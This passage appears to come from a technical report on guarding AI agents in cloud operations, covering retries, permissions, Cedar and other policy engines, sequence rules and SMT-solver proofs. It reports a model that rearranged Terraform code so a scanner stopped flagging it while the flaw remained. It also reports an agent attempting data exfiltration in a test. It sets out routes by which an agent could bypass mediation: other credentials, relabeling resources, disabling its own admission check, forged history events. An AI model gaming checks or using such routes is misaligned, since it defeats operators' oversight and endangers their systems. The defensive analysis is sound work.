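*Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) describes such systems mathematically. Its "dual-state" design keeps the workflow's progress separate from the text the model generates. Each generation step has a fixed check, called a guard, and the workflow moves to the next step only if the guard accepts the output. Otherwise, the model tries again with the guard's error message added to its input.

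Suppose every attempt passes the guard with probability at least ε, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance that R attempts all fail is then at most (1−ε)^R. For a workflow of K steps to finish with probability δ, each step needs R ≥ ln(1−δ^(1/K))/ln(1−ε) attempts. If ε is 0.5, a five-step workflow needs up to nine attempts per step to finish 99% of the time.

The assumption about ε is strong, and Jouini's results suggest that it fails in practice. If GPT-4o had a 70.4% chance of solving every task at each attempt, only 0.8% of tasks would have remained unsolved after four attempts, but 15.6% did. Tasks range from easy to nearly impossible for a model, and ε has to hold for the hardest one.

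Thompson tested 13 small open models on three programming tasks, with 50 trials of each and up to three retries. The largest gain in success rate was for StarCoder2, which went from 0% to 66% on a password validator with retries. Yi-Coder 9B went from 56% to 98% on a template engine. Models that already did well had little room to improve, and the smallest almost never succeeded with or without retries. None of the tasks involved cloud infrastructure. The baseline was a single attempt, so the results do not separate the benefit of error messages from the benefit of trying again.

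In a further experiment, the models wrote the tests that their own code had to pass. On a password task, the largest of three models succeeded in only 14% of trials, and it often failed because its tests were wrong. Thompson concludes that a model cannot serve as its own source of truth, and recommends that a person check the tests before the model starts writing the code.

### When retries only satisfy the check

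The bound describes how often a proposal passes the guard, not how often it is right. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) asked three models to fix security warnings in Terraform code, with one attempt each. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cleared 83.3% of the warnings. The researchers could compare the plans before and after for 14 of its repairs to real-world code, and ten of these had left the flaw in place. In nine cases, the code granted permissions over every resource, and the model had only rearranged it so that the scanner no longer flagged the problem.

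Alsaid and colleagues emphasise the resulting rate of 71%, or ten of 14 repairs. After they supplied missing parts of the test environment, they could examine another 31 repairs, and none had this fault. The rate across all 45 is therefore 22%, which is still far too high for a company that treats a cleared warning as proof of a repair.

Generating more drafts does not make up for a weak check. If a fraction p of drafts are right, and the check accepts right drafts with probability T and wrong ones with probability F, the share of accepted drafts that are right is pT/(pT + (1−p)F), however many drafts are generated. This formula is behind the ceiling in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026). If the check accepts every right draft and a tenth of the wrong ones, 99% of accepted drafts are right on a task where p is 0.9, but only 53% where p is 0.1.

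Easy tasks pass early, so most retries go to harder ones. This is why the rate of false positives rises with the number of attempts, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found. If a task has no right answer, the same check lets a wrong one through 34% of the time within four independent attempts and 88% within 20. The shop's search for disk space could be such a task. If every unattached volume is still needed, an agent that proposes one after another will get approval only for a volume that the checks wrongly treat as unneeded.

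Retries are most useful when the error message identifies something the model can fix, such as a missing field, and when passing the check is good evidence that the change is right. Rerunning the check on an unchanged proposal makes sense if the network failed during the first run. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a system that repeats an unreliable check until it passes, without recording the attempts, will accumulate proposals that passed by luck. A reviewer who can see the number of attempts has good reason to look more closely at a firewall change that passed on its ninth attempt than at one that passed on its first.

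## Permissions and policy engines

A proposal can name a real volume and pass every type check but still be something the agent should not be allowed to do. Permissions determine which actions the agent's identity can take on which resources. A policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules outside the model, then allows or denies each request within those limits. Permissions come first because they work even against mistakes nobody foresaw. If the agent's identity lacks permission to delete volumes, requests to delete one will fail, whatever mistake caused them.

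### What the agent cannot reach

An agent needs its own identity. Kiro instead acted with the permissions of the engineer using it. When an agent uses a person's identity, the audit log also cannot show which of them made a change.

When an agent serves people with different access rights, its own permissions can be too broad for some of them. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of an AWS guide, describes an agent that searches claims records. Even if the agent's query is too broad, the data store returns only the data the user's role allows.

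Least privilege means giving an identity only the operations and resources its job requires. For ordinary software, engineers can work these out from the code. S&P Global (2026) describes an AWS tool, Policy Autopilot, that drafts permissions from the AWS calls it finds in code. Working from code is less effective for an agent, which chooses its calls while it runs, so the shop has to start from the agent's job. It might let the agent read logs and settings, restart application servers and change one database's firewall, but not delete volumes. An engineer would then have to get up whenever a disk filled at night. If that happens twice a year, the shop should probably accept it rather than write a rule about deletions. The examples below assume it happens more often.

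An agent proves its identity with a credential, such as a token or key. Cloud providers can issue temporary credentials that expire within minutes or hours. Expiry protects against credentials that people leave lying around, such as the token in the PocketOS case. HKU SPACE's *Govern AI agent tool access with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, another reposted AWS guide, uses the term "credential sprawl" for secrets scattered across local configuration files. Expiry does little to prevent misuse of a live credential, since an agent needs only seconds to delete a volume. A safer design gives the agent no production credential. The agent sends its proposal to a separate program, the executor, which holds the credential and uses it only after the checks have passed.

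Production and test systems belong in separate cloud accounts. Then, even if the agent confuses the two, a credential from the test account has no rights in production unless somebody grants them. Backups belong in a third account, so that an identity that can delete a production volume cannot also delete its backups.

### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that every change passes through the check. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it among their principles for secure computer systems in 1975. It is hard to achieve in the cloud, where many routes lead to the same result. Suppose the shop puts a perfect rule about deletions in front of its agent's tools. The agent could still run the provider's command-line program on a server whose own role allows deletions. It could remove the volume from a Terraform file, and the deployment pipeline would then delete it under the pipeline's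 own identity. It could also find and use a forgotten token. A change made by any of these routes never reaches the policy engine, the solver or the human reviewer, so none of them can stop it.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the AgentCore gateway as a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, but also explains that enforcement applies to traffic routed through the gateway. The model could therefore bypass the checkpoint through any other route the customer has left open.

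AWS Greenlight, the service that turns behavioural guidelines into rules, closes some of them. It denies network destinations as well as tools by default, and can enforce its rules in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). However, its permission analysis covers only the runtime and gateway that the customer names, and does not confirm that the agent cannot reach another gateway. AWS documents this limit, and CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson on it.

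A company can look for other routes by listing every identity that has permission to delete a production volume. This list is better evidence than having engineers try to delete a dummy volume from the agent's environment, because each failed attempt shows only that one route is closed. AWS also lets a company deny an operation to every identity in an account except one. If the shop reserves volume deletion for the executor in this way, the pipeline and the forgotten token can no longer delete volumes, even if nobody had thought of them.

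### One request through a policy engine

Cedar, the rule language that AWS uses for its agent gateway, shows how a policy engine decides whether to allow a tool call. Suppose the agent calls a tool to delete the volume with "old" in its name. The engine receives the principal (who is making the request), the action (the requested operation), the resource (what the operation would affect) and the context, which holds other facts the rules may consider, such as the time and the arguments of the call.

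The principal can be trusted more than the arguments because the gateway takes it from a signed token, which the model cannot alter. The model supplies the arguments, and the rules can only restrict them to acceptable values.

Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids requests. Its scope specifies the principals, actions and resources it covers, and it may have further conditions. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine can skip rules whose scope does not match the request and evaluate only the rest. The engine allows the request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. If no rule matches, it denies the request, a behavior called default deny. The order of the rules does not affect the decision.

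Under this scheme, a new permit can only widen what the agent may do, and a new forbid can only narrow it. The shop's security team can forbid public access to databases once, and no permit that another team writes later will override that. However, Cedar ignores any rule whose evaluation fails with an error, for instance because the rule refers to a missing fact. This is safe for a permit, because the request then needs some other permit, but ignoring a forbid can let a dangerous request through.

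The agent then needs to learn the outcome. In a cloud operations design published by Oracle, the engine returns ALLOW or DENY with the rule that matched and the reason. The agents in the Carnegie Mellon study used such explanations to find a permitted way to do the job. But an explanation can also reveal a way around the rule. For example, an agent that learns its request was denied because the volume is labeled "production" may change the label if it can edit labels. The agent must therefore not have write access to the data its rules depend on.

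AWS's gateway also omits tools from the agent's list if the rules would deny them whatever the arguments. This mostly prevents wasted attempts, since the gateway would deny those calls anyway. AWS argues that a model can't try to use a tool missing from its list, but a model could guess a common name.

### The volume deletion as a rule

The shop wants its agent to delete a volume only if no service is attached to it and it has a recent backup that somebody, or some program, has verified by restoring it. In Cedar, with invented names for the shop's inventory, the rule could look like this:

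```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"shop-operations",
  action == Action::"DeleteVolume",
  resource is Volume
)
when {
  resource.attachedServices == 0 &&
  resource.backupVerified &&
  resource.backupAgeHours <= 24
};
```

The table applies it to the volume that holds the old orders and to a disposable volume left over from a load test.

| Fact in the inventory | Old orders | Load test |
|---|---|---|
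| Attached services | 0 | 0 |
| Verified backup | No | Yes |
| Age of backup | No backup | 6 hours |
| Verdict | Deny | Allow |

Both volumes pass the first condition, the only one the agent considered. The old orders fail the second, so the permit doesn't match, and default deny stops the deletion. The rule protects the archive because it has no backup, so the rule doesn't need information about tax audits or any other reason for keeping the archive.

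An engineer might try to get the same effect by permitting all deletions and forbidding those where the backup is more than 24 hours old. This fails on the old orders, which have no backup and therefore no backup age to compare. Evaluation ends in an error, Cedar ignores the forbid rule, and the broad permit allows the deletion. Cedar's validator helps authors avoid such mistakes if they declare the types of their data, but for irreversible operations it is safer to write a permit that lists every required condition.

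The 24-hour limit is also somewhat crude. It would block the deletion of an archive that hasn't changed for fourteen months and has a verified backup from last year, even though a newer backup would be no safer. A better condition would require the backup to be newer than the last write to the volume.

The shop couldn't put this rule into AWS's agent gateway as written. AWS's *Schema constraints* requires the resource to be the gateway itself, and customers cannot define new types such as "Volume". An ordinary rule there can use only the caller's identity, the time and the tool's input parameters. A "backup verified" parameter would only repeat the agent's own claim, so the deletion tool should look up the backup itself and refuse if there is none. The shop could also run Cedar in its own executor and supply the facts from its own code, or use a rule about earlier calls.

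### Policy engines in use

Amazon made AgentCore's policy feature generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The feature records its decisions in the customer's logs. One engine can hold up to 1,000 policies of up to 10 KB each. Text matching supports only simple wildcards, according to AWS's *Limitations*.

The gateway treats a text parameter as plain text, so a rule on firewall changes that forbids the exact text "0.0.0.0/0", which means all IPv4 addresses, would miss a pair of requests that each open half of them. It would also miss "::/0", the IPv6 equivalent. A rule that permits only the names of approved server groups does not have these gaps.

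Before turning on such rules, a company will want to know what they would block. The gateway has a mode that logs verdicts without enforcing them. Greenlight shows which of the agent's recorded calls a proposed rule change would stop. Both can reveal false blocks, but only for situations that resemble the recorded ones. Greenlight's first users are mostly still planning. Pogorelec names Delta Air Lines, which intends to verify that its agents follow airline policies, and LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages.

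Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine, is more general. It takes any structured data as input, such as a saved Terraform plan, and evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. The calling program has to enforce the result. Rule authors also have to set default deny themselves. If no rule produces an answer and the author has set no default, the result is "undefined", which a carelessly written calling program might treat as permission. Rego lets authors express more than Cedar, which limits what they can write so that other software can analyse the rules. Rego is better suited to checking a whole Terraform plan, which involves going through a long list of changes.

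Kubernetes has its own checkpoint, called admission control. When a request to create, change or delete something arrives, the Kubernetes control plane first checks who sent it and whether their role allows it. Admission controllers can then modify or reject the request before Kubernetes stores the result. They do not check requests that only read data. A company can write its rules inside Kubernetes or configure Kubernetes to call an outside service such as Open Policy Agent. Because admission control is part of the control plane, it applies to people, pipelines and agents, which makes it closer to complete mediation than a gateway in front of one agent.

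It still has gaps. An administrator chooses which kinds of object each outside check covers, and Kubernetes treats the number of copies of an application as a separate item, "scale", within the application's record. A check that covers only the record itself will miss a request that sets "scale" to zero, which removes every copy. Kubernetes also exempts changes to the configuration of these outside checks from the checks themselves, so that a broken check cannot lock administrators out. An agent with permission to edit that configuration can therefore turn off its own guardrail.

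Oracle's design addresses cloud operations directly. Its sample rules include banning the deletion of production resources without an approved change request and requiring human approval for specified irreversible operations. In one example, an agent cleaning up idle machines proposes to terminate several of them. A component converts each proposal into facts such as the environment, labels and approval status, and the engine denies any that would remove a production machine without an approved request. The denial stops the termination only if the execution layer is set up to enforce it. Oracle calls the design a conceptual reference architecture, not a product, and reports no measurements. It explicitly limits the term "verification" to the structured plan, excluding the model and the agent as a whole.

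Evaluating a rule takes little time compared with a model call. *Cedar* (2024) reports that Cedar performs far better than both Rego and OpenFGA, another open-source authorisation system. AWS attributes Cedar's speed partly to its lack of loops, which keeps evaluation time roughly proportional to input size in common cases. The shop's whole check could still take much longer, because fetching the backup records over a network may well take more time than applying the rule. Kubernetes waits ten seconds by default, and at most 30, for an outside check to respond. If the check doesn't respond, Kubernetes rejects the request unless an administrator has configured it to continue. If requests are rejected, an outage of the shop's policy service also blocks repairs, possibly including repairs to the policy service itself.

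### Rules about sequences

Some of the most useful operating rules concern order. For example, the shop could require a successful snapshot (a copy of a volume at one moment) before the agent deletes the volume. An ordinary Cedar rule can't express this because Cedar considers each request alone. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, a second language that AWS released for such rules. Dogwood keeps all of Cedar and adds conditions about an agent's earlier tool calls and their results. It can test whether something happened within a period, count how often it happened, or add up amounts.

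AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came back within the past hour. The shop's rule would similarly permit deleting a volume only if a tool had reported a completed snapshot of that same volume within the past 24 hours. If the rule didn't require the snapshot to be of the same volume, a snapshot of any empty disk would let the agent delete the archive.

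On AWS, the rule also has to look for a status check that returned "completed", not just a successful response to the snapshot request. That response comes back almost at once with the status "pending", while the copying continues in the background. A rule that accepted it would let the agent delete the volume before the copy was complete. Even a "completed" status shows only that a copy exists, and the shop needs a test restore to find out whether the data is usable.

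Agents often make calls in parallel, which can defeat a sequence rule that looks correct. In an AWS example that InfoQ retells, a rule caps an agent's transfers at $5,000 in total, and the agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, it allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed yet; if it adds up requests, it denies the third. A limit on how many servers an agent may restart in ten minutes would have the same problem if it counted only completed restarts.

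All of this depends on the history, which AWS's product keeps separately for each session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. The snapshot rule is still safe, because the engine finds no snapshot in the history and denies the deletion. But a limit on restarts starts counting from zero again, and AWS warns that such limits apply only within a session. A ban on contacting outsiders after reading confidential data also lapses in a new session. The shop should therefore let its own program, not the agent, choose the session identifier, and should enforce any limit that must hold across sessions somewhere else.

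Conditions also cannot look back more than 24 hours, so a snapshot from Friday evening no longer counts when a person approves the deletion on Monday. Adding or changing a sequence rule ends all open sessions, which could interrupt an agent in the middle of an incident. The gateway and everything it controls must be in the same AWS account and region. A company that keeps production in its own account, as it should, will need a gateway there too, and test and production will have separate histories.

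A company that builds its own system takes on more work. AWS intends the free version of Dogwood for testing and exploration, not for live decisions. InfoQ lists what a live system would need, including trustworthy timestamps, proof of where each event came from, durable storage and strict separation between customers. An agent that could write a false "snapshot completed" event into the log could satisfy the rule without a snapshot. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, also a repost from AWS, says agents in AWS's service never access the stored history.

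Sequence rules are also harder to analyze. Cedar's analysis tools can prove properties of a set of rules for all possible requests, but InfoQ reports that they cannot handle Dogwood's conditions. AWS kept the two languages separate for this reason. Greenlight, released four months later, does search possible orders of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, according to Dickson. For now it seems sensible to write the most important invariants in plain Cedar and to use history only where a rule needs it.

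### When the rules work and the change is still harmful

A policy engine can apply every rule correctly to facts that are wrong. The shop's inventory might list a backup as verified because a program restored it, even though the program never compared the contents. Dickson gives a similar example for Greenlight. Its analysis takes the tools' reports as given, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". He also notes that a rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another. If half of the shop's servers are labeled "production" and the other half "prod", a rule that matches only "production" will appear to work but leave the other half unprotected.

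Facts also go out of date. Suppose the inventory refreshes every hour, and an engineer attaches a service to a volume ten minutes after the last refresh. The rule would still read "0 attached services" and allow the deletion. AWS would probably prevent the harm here, because it blocks the deletion of a volume that is attached to a server. But no similar check protects a volume if someone deleted its only backup a few minutes ago. The executor should therefore reread the facts from the control plane immediately before it acts, and lock the volume and its backup while it does so.

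Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Infotech whom CBINEWS also quotes, asks what Greenlight will do when an agent tries something that nobody wrote a rule for. Default deny handles the case where no permit covers a tool. The agent can't use the tool, and the likely harm is a false block. But many gaps are in the rules for permitted tools. If a permit to change the firewall has no condition on source addresses, the agent can open the firewall to the whole internet. The engine can't tell whether the permit's author left that condition out on purpose.

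The hardest cases are actions that a sound rule permits but that do harm in particular circumstances. Restarting an application server is usually harmless, but during the metastable failure in the hotel-booking test, in which retries kept the system overloaded, taking one more server out of service even briefly would have worsened the overload. An agent can also cause harm through many small steps. Each of 50 firewall changes may open a database to one more approved group of servers, until most of the company can reach it. A sequence rule can limit how many such changes an agent makes in a day, but only if someone anticipated the problem when writing the rules.

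Even the deletion rule has a weakness of this kind. Suppose the agent is denied permission to delete the old orders, takes a snapshot, verifies it and asks again. All three conditions now hold, and the engine correctly allows the deletion. If the shop's backup system removes snapshots after 35 days, as a routine setting might, the last copy of the orders will then disappear without any further request from the agent. The rule needs a fourth condition, that the backup will last as long as the company has to keep the data, which only the finance department knows.

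## Proving properties of a change with a solver

A policy engine evaluates one request at a time, so it can determine whether a computer at one address may connect to the shop's orders database. The shop needs to know that no computer on the internet can connect, and testing every address on every port would take 281 trillion requests. An SMT solver can check all of these requests together.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether any values of a formula's variables make the formula true. The "theories" are rules for particular kinds of data, such as whole numbers, text or bit vectors (fixed-length rows of binary digits). The solver returns "satisfiable" with values that make the formula true, "unsatisfiable", or "unknown" if it cannot determine the answer. To prove that an invariant holds, an engineer writes a formula that describes a violation. If the formula is unsatisfiable,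 no violation is possible in the system as the formula describes it.

### The firewall rule as a formula

The shop's private network uses the addresses that begin with 10, written 10.0.0.0/8. The /8 means that the first eight of an address's 32 bits are fixed. The application servers have addresses in 10.2.0.0/16, where the first 16 bits are fixed. The invariant is that no packet from outside 10.0.0.0/8 can reach port 5432, where the database listens.

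A formula can use a mask to test whether an address is in a range. The operation "src & 0xFF000000" keeps the first eight bits of the source address and sets the rest to zero. ("0x" marks a number in base 16, in which two digits stand for eight bits.) The address is in 10.0.0.0/8 exactly when the result is 0x0A000000, because 0A is 10 in base 16.

Suppose the firewall has one rule already, which lets administrators in 10.1.0.0/16 connect to port 22. The agent proposes a rule that opens port 5432 to all addresses. A packet gets through if it matches either rule:

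```
Allowed   = (port = 22   and src & 0xFFFF0000 = 0x0A010000)
         or (port = 5432 and src & 0x00000000 = 0x00000000)

Violation = Allowed and port = 5432
            and src & 0xFF000000 ≠ 0x0A000000
```

The mask in the new rule is all zeros, so the rule matches every address. The solver finds that "Violation" is satisfiable and might return src = 0xCB007107, which is the address 203.0.113.7. This counterexample can be included in the error message for the agent's next attempt.

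The agent then limits the rule to the application servers:

```
Allowed   = (port = 22   and src & 0xFFFF0000 = 0x0A010000)
         or (port = 5432 and src & 0xFFFF0000 = 0x0A020000)
```

A violation must be on port 5432, so only the new rule could allow it. That rule requires the first eight bits of the address to be 0A, and a violation requires them to be something else. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and the solver can prove this from the contradiction in those eight bits without trying any addresses.

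The solver also catches a change that opens the address space in two halves, because each half contains addresses outside 10.0.0.0/8 and so produces a counterexample. For one new rule, a few lines of ordinary code that compare two ranges would work equally well. A solver is more useful when dozens of allow and deny rules interact.

The proof covers only the property in the formula. A firewall that blocks everything would also pass, although customers still couldn't check out. The shop therefore needs a second formula, which describes a packet from an application server that the firewall drops:

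```
Blocked = src & 0xFFFF0000 = 0x0A020000 and port = 5432
          and not Allowed
```

This is unsatisfiable for the corrected rule, so every application server can get through the firewall. But both formulas use 32-bit addresses, so they do not cover IPv6, whose addresses have 128 bits. They also describe the source address as the firewall receives it. If a relay server inside the private network accepts connections from the internet and forwards them under its own address, strangers can reach the database even though the proof is correct.

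### Zelkova and its successors

Amazon has used this method on its customers' access policies since at least 2018. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates policies into formulas. The variables represent who is making the request, the action, the resource and conditions such as the source address. Zelkova encodes the address with masks like those above. To compare two policies, Zelkova uses a solver to look for a request that one allows and the other does not. A security team can therefore write its requirement as a policy, such as "only computers in the university's network may read these files", and compare every other policy with it.

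Such a comparison can find mistakes that are very hard to see in the text. Backes and colleagues describe two policies for a message queue that both seem to accept messages from only one source. In one, the condition has the prefix "ForAllValues", which requires the source to match only if the request names one. A request that names no source satisfies the condition, so anybody can write to the queue. Zelkova correctly marks that policy as open to the world and the other as closed.

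In 2018 Amazon's services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. In a random sample of a million questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds, including the time to translate the policies. These policies have no loops, which makes questions easier to solve, but their text patterns can make a question very hard in the worst case. Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. The open-source solver Z3 was the fastest on about 96% of questions. Amazon's extension of Z3 was the fastest on only 525 of a million satisfiable questions, but on many of those the other solvers would have run indefinitely.

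The volume has grown a great deal since then. Whalen reports in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* that Amazon makes more than a billion solver calls a day, including checks of security policies and network protections. According to *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, one solver, cvc5, now handles about a billion calls a day alone. These totals include work unrelated to access policies, such as checking software.

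Rungta (2022), in *A billion SMT queries a day*, warns that a correct answer is useful only if somebody asks the right question. AWS therefore asks standard questions on its customers' behalf, such as whether a storage bucket is public. "Public" also needs a definition, and *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* explains that, among other conditions, Zelkova treats a policy as public if it allows access from more than a set number of addresses. This check took under three seconds for 99.999% of the policies evaluated.

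Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but several policies usually determine whether AWS allows a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) explains why combining separate results can give the wrong answer. Suppose a role called Ace, in account 111, wants to read a photo from a bucket in account 222. The bucket's policy grants access to account 111 without mentioning Ace, and Ace's own policy allows it to read the bucket. AWS allows the request because account 111 can delegate its access to Ace. But the bucket's policy, analysed alone, does not allow Ace's request, so a security check that required both policies to allow it would wrongly report that Ace cannot read the photo.

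Amazon's newer tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, models the delegation by evaluating the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for the whole account. Barnett and colleagues compared its results with those of the software that allows or denies real requests, using about 1,500 test cases that covered the ways policies can combine, and the results matched in every case. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation. It gave wrong answers in two unusual situations, so AWS corrected the documentation. A company that built its own model from the uncorrected documentation might have copied those errors into its proofs.

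The tool serves about two million requests a week. Its median response time is 182 milliseconds, and 99% of responses take no more than 349 milliseconds, well inside the two-second limit in the online shop's example targets. One group at Amazon uses it much like a guardrail, to check proposed changes to the permission limits for a whole organisation. Like the two firewall formulas, the tool checks for new access that nobody should have and for the loss of permissions that applications need.

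Solvers can also check networks. The tool SecGuru compares firewall lists and routing tables, but it can't determine whether traffic can cross the whole network, according to *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*. The paper describes an Amazon method that combines several kinds of solver to answer such questions. A company could use a whole-network analysis to find a second gateway to its database. The analysis would probably still miss the relay server in the earlier example, because that forwarding happens in a program, not in the network's configuration.

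The papers by Backes et al. and Barnett et al., all of whom worked at Amazon, are good evidence that solvers are fast enough to check permissions at a very large scale. The papers don't report how many dangerous policies the checks stopped, and the checks analyse rules that people or programs have already written, not the actions of an AI agent.

### VeriGuard

A proof can also cover the guardrail's own code. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes the guardrail as a short Python program, and a verifier proves properties of that program before anyone uses it.

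From a security request in ordinary language and a description of the agent, the model writes a function that returns "allow" or "deny" and lists the conditions that the function must meet. Another step looks for ambiguities in the request and resolves them by asking the user or choosing the most plausible reading. The system then generates and runs tests. Finally, a verifier called Nagini, which relies on an SMT solver, tries to prove that whenever the function's inputs meet the preconditions, its result meets the postconditions. If the proof fails, the system returns the error to the model, which tries again.

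Suppose the shop used VeriGuard for volume deletions. A postcondition could be that the function never returns "allow" when "backup_verified" is false. Nagini could prove this for every input, which no set of tests can do.

The proof happens once, so at run time the system only calls the finished function before each action. But in the experiments, another language model extracted the function's inputs from the agent's text. If that model reads "the nightly backup job ran" and sets "backup_verified" to true, the proven function will return "allow", which is correct for that input, and the agent will delete a volume whose backup was never verified.

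Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents in ten settings such as finance and online shopping. The attacks include planted instructions, false entries in the agent's memory and hidden triggers in its planning examples. The researchers compared VeriGuard with a plain neural guardrail, a language model that received the same information and judged directly whether an action broke the policy.

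| Agent's model | Successful attacks with no defence | Task success with no attack | Task success under attack, neural guardrail | Task success under attack, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 61.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 70.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 99.8% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard and the neural guardrail both stopped every attack, but agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard. Much of that difference may come from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task success was 63.3% when VeriGuard blocked the offending tool call and asked the agent for a new plan, compared with 40.2% for the neural guardrail. When VeriGuard only blocked the call, task success was 38.1%. When it only asked for a new plan, task success was 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded.

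The researchers also added VeriGuard's components one at a time. The first draft of the policy function reduced the attack success rate from about 53% to 10%. The next steps reduced it to zero before the formal proof, so the benchmark could not show any extra security from the proof. The proof can still be useful because its purpose is to cover inputs that no benchmark contains, but this experiment supports writing policies as code and testing them more than it supports proving them.

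Two further tests measured access control. VeriGuard made no mistakes on questions about hospital databases. On web tasks that barred some users from certain actions, it caught 99% to 100% of forbidden actions, depending on the model. Between 5% and 9% of its refusals blocked permitted actions. AGrail, a competing system without formal proofs, had higher overall accuracy on the web tasks, at 98.4% compared with VeriGuard's best of 97.2%.

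### The Provably Secure Agent Guardrail

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the solver while the agent works. The system accepts only structured actions from a short list. Ordinary code translates each action into a formula and adds the current state and the safety rules. Z3 then checks whether all of these can be true together. The system runs the action if they can and blocks it if they contradict each other.

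The main test involved payments. The agent had a daily limit of 500 and a privilege level of 1, and it needed a level of 10 or more to change the limit. The researchers wrote 90 tasks. In 30 of them, the agent tried to exceed the limit by splitting a payment into parts. In another 30, it tried to change the rules or raise its own privileges. The other 30 were legitimate payments.

In one run, the agent had already sent 350 when it proposed to send another 250. The solver found that 350 + 250 ≤ 500 is false, so the system blocked the payment. The system also listed the facts and rules that caused the contradiction, which would help an engineer explain a refusal.

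The table gives the accuracy that Wu and colleagues report. This appears to be the share of the 60 attacks that each guardrail stopped, judging from the paper's other scores.

| Agent's model | Rules that consider each action alone | Language model as judge | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
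| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% |

The solver also allowed all the legitimate payments. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. Z3 took 0.44 milliseconds on average, and 99% of its checks finished within 2.29 milliseconds. The language model took about 15 seconds per decision. These times are not quite comparable, because the solver's figure excludes reading and translating the action.

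The test shows the value of tracking state, but it did not use a solver's ability to cover many possibilities at once, because every value in it was a known number. The simple rules often failed because they did not track earlier payments. A policy engine with a running total would also have blocked the second payment, using one addition and one comparison. Wu and colleagues present their experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a statistical measure of security.

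In their other test, Kimi K2.5 made a single 12-round attempt to take confidential data out of a simulated company. The agent could read the data only from the internal network, and reading it permanently marked the session as contaminated, which blocked the session from connecting to the internet. The agent read the data in the sixth round, spent the remaining rounds looking for a way to send it out, and then gave up, calling its position a "catch-22".

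### What the safety theorem requires

Wu and colleagues also prove that if the system starts in a safe state, every state it reaches will be safe, whatever the agent proposes. The proof works by induction, one action at a time. If the solver finds a contradiction, the action does not run, so the state does not change. If it finds none, the action runs and, according to the proof, the new state obeys the rules.

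The theorem assumes complete mediation, so it doesn't cover an action that reaches the control plane by another route. It also assumes that the translation into logic is correct, that the agent can't change the rules or the record of the state, and that actions have no effects beyond those in the formula. A person can check the translation of three kinds of payment action by hand. Cloud operations are harder to translate because some have hidden steps, as in the spot machine example.

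Even with these assumptions, there is a gap in the step where the solver finds no contradiction. A satisfiable formula has at least one set of values that makes it true. The system's check therefore establishes that the action can have a safe outcome, but a guardrail needs to know that it can't have an unsafe one. If s is the current state, a is the action and t is a possible next state, the two checks are:

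```
Consistency check:  Step(s, a, t) and Safe(t)
                    run the action if satisfiable

Violation check:    Step(s, a, t) and not Safe(t)
                    run the action if unsatisfiable
```

The checks give the same verdict when the current state and the action allow exactly one next state. That state is either safe or unsafe, so exactly one of the two formulas is satisfiable. The payment test met this condition because 350 plus 250 can only be 600. In the formal model that Wu and colleagues use, each action also has exactly one result, so their theorem holds for systems that fit the model.

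In cloud systems, some facts are often unknown and some actions have several possible results. Suppose a rule allows a volume to be deleted only if it has a verified backup, and the lookup of the backup record fails. If the formula leaves "backup verified" as a free variable, the solver can set it to true. The consistency check then succeeds, so the guardrail allows the deletion because a verified backup might exist. The violation check finds the case where the volume has no verified backup, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

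| Situation | Consistency formula | Violation formula | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send 100 after 350, limit 500 | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Allow |
| Send 250 after 350, limit 500 | Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | Block |
| Delete a volume, backup unknown | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Block |
| Restart five servers, of which three to five return, when four must run | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Block |
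| Delete a volume that the inventory lists as both attached and unattached | Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Block and correct the inventory |

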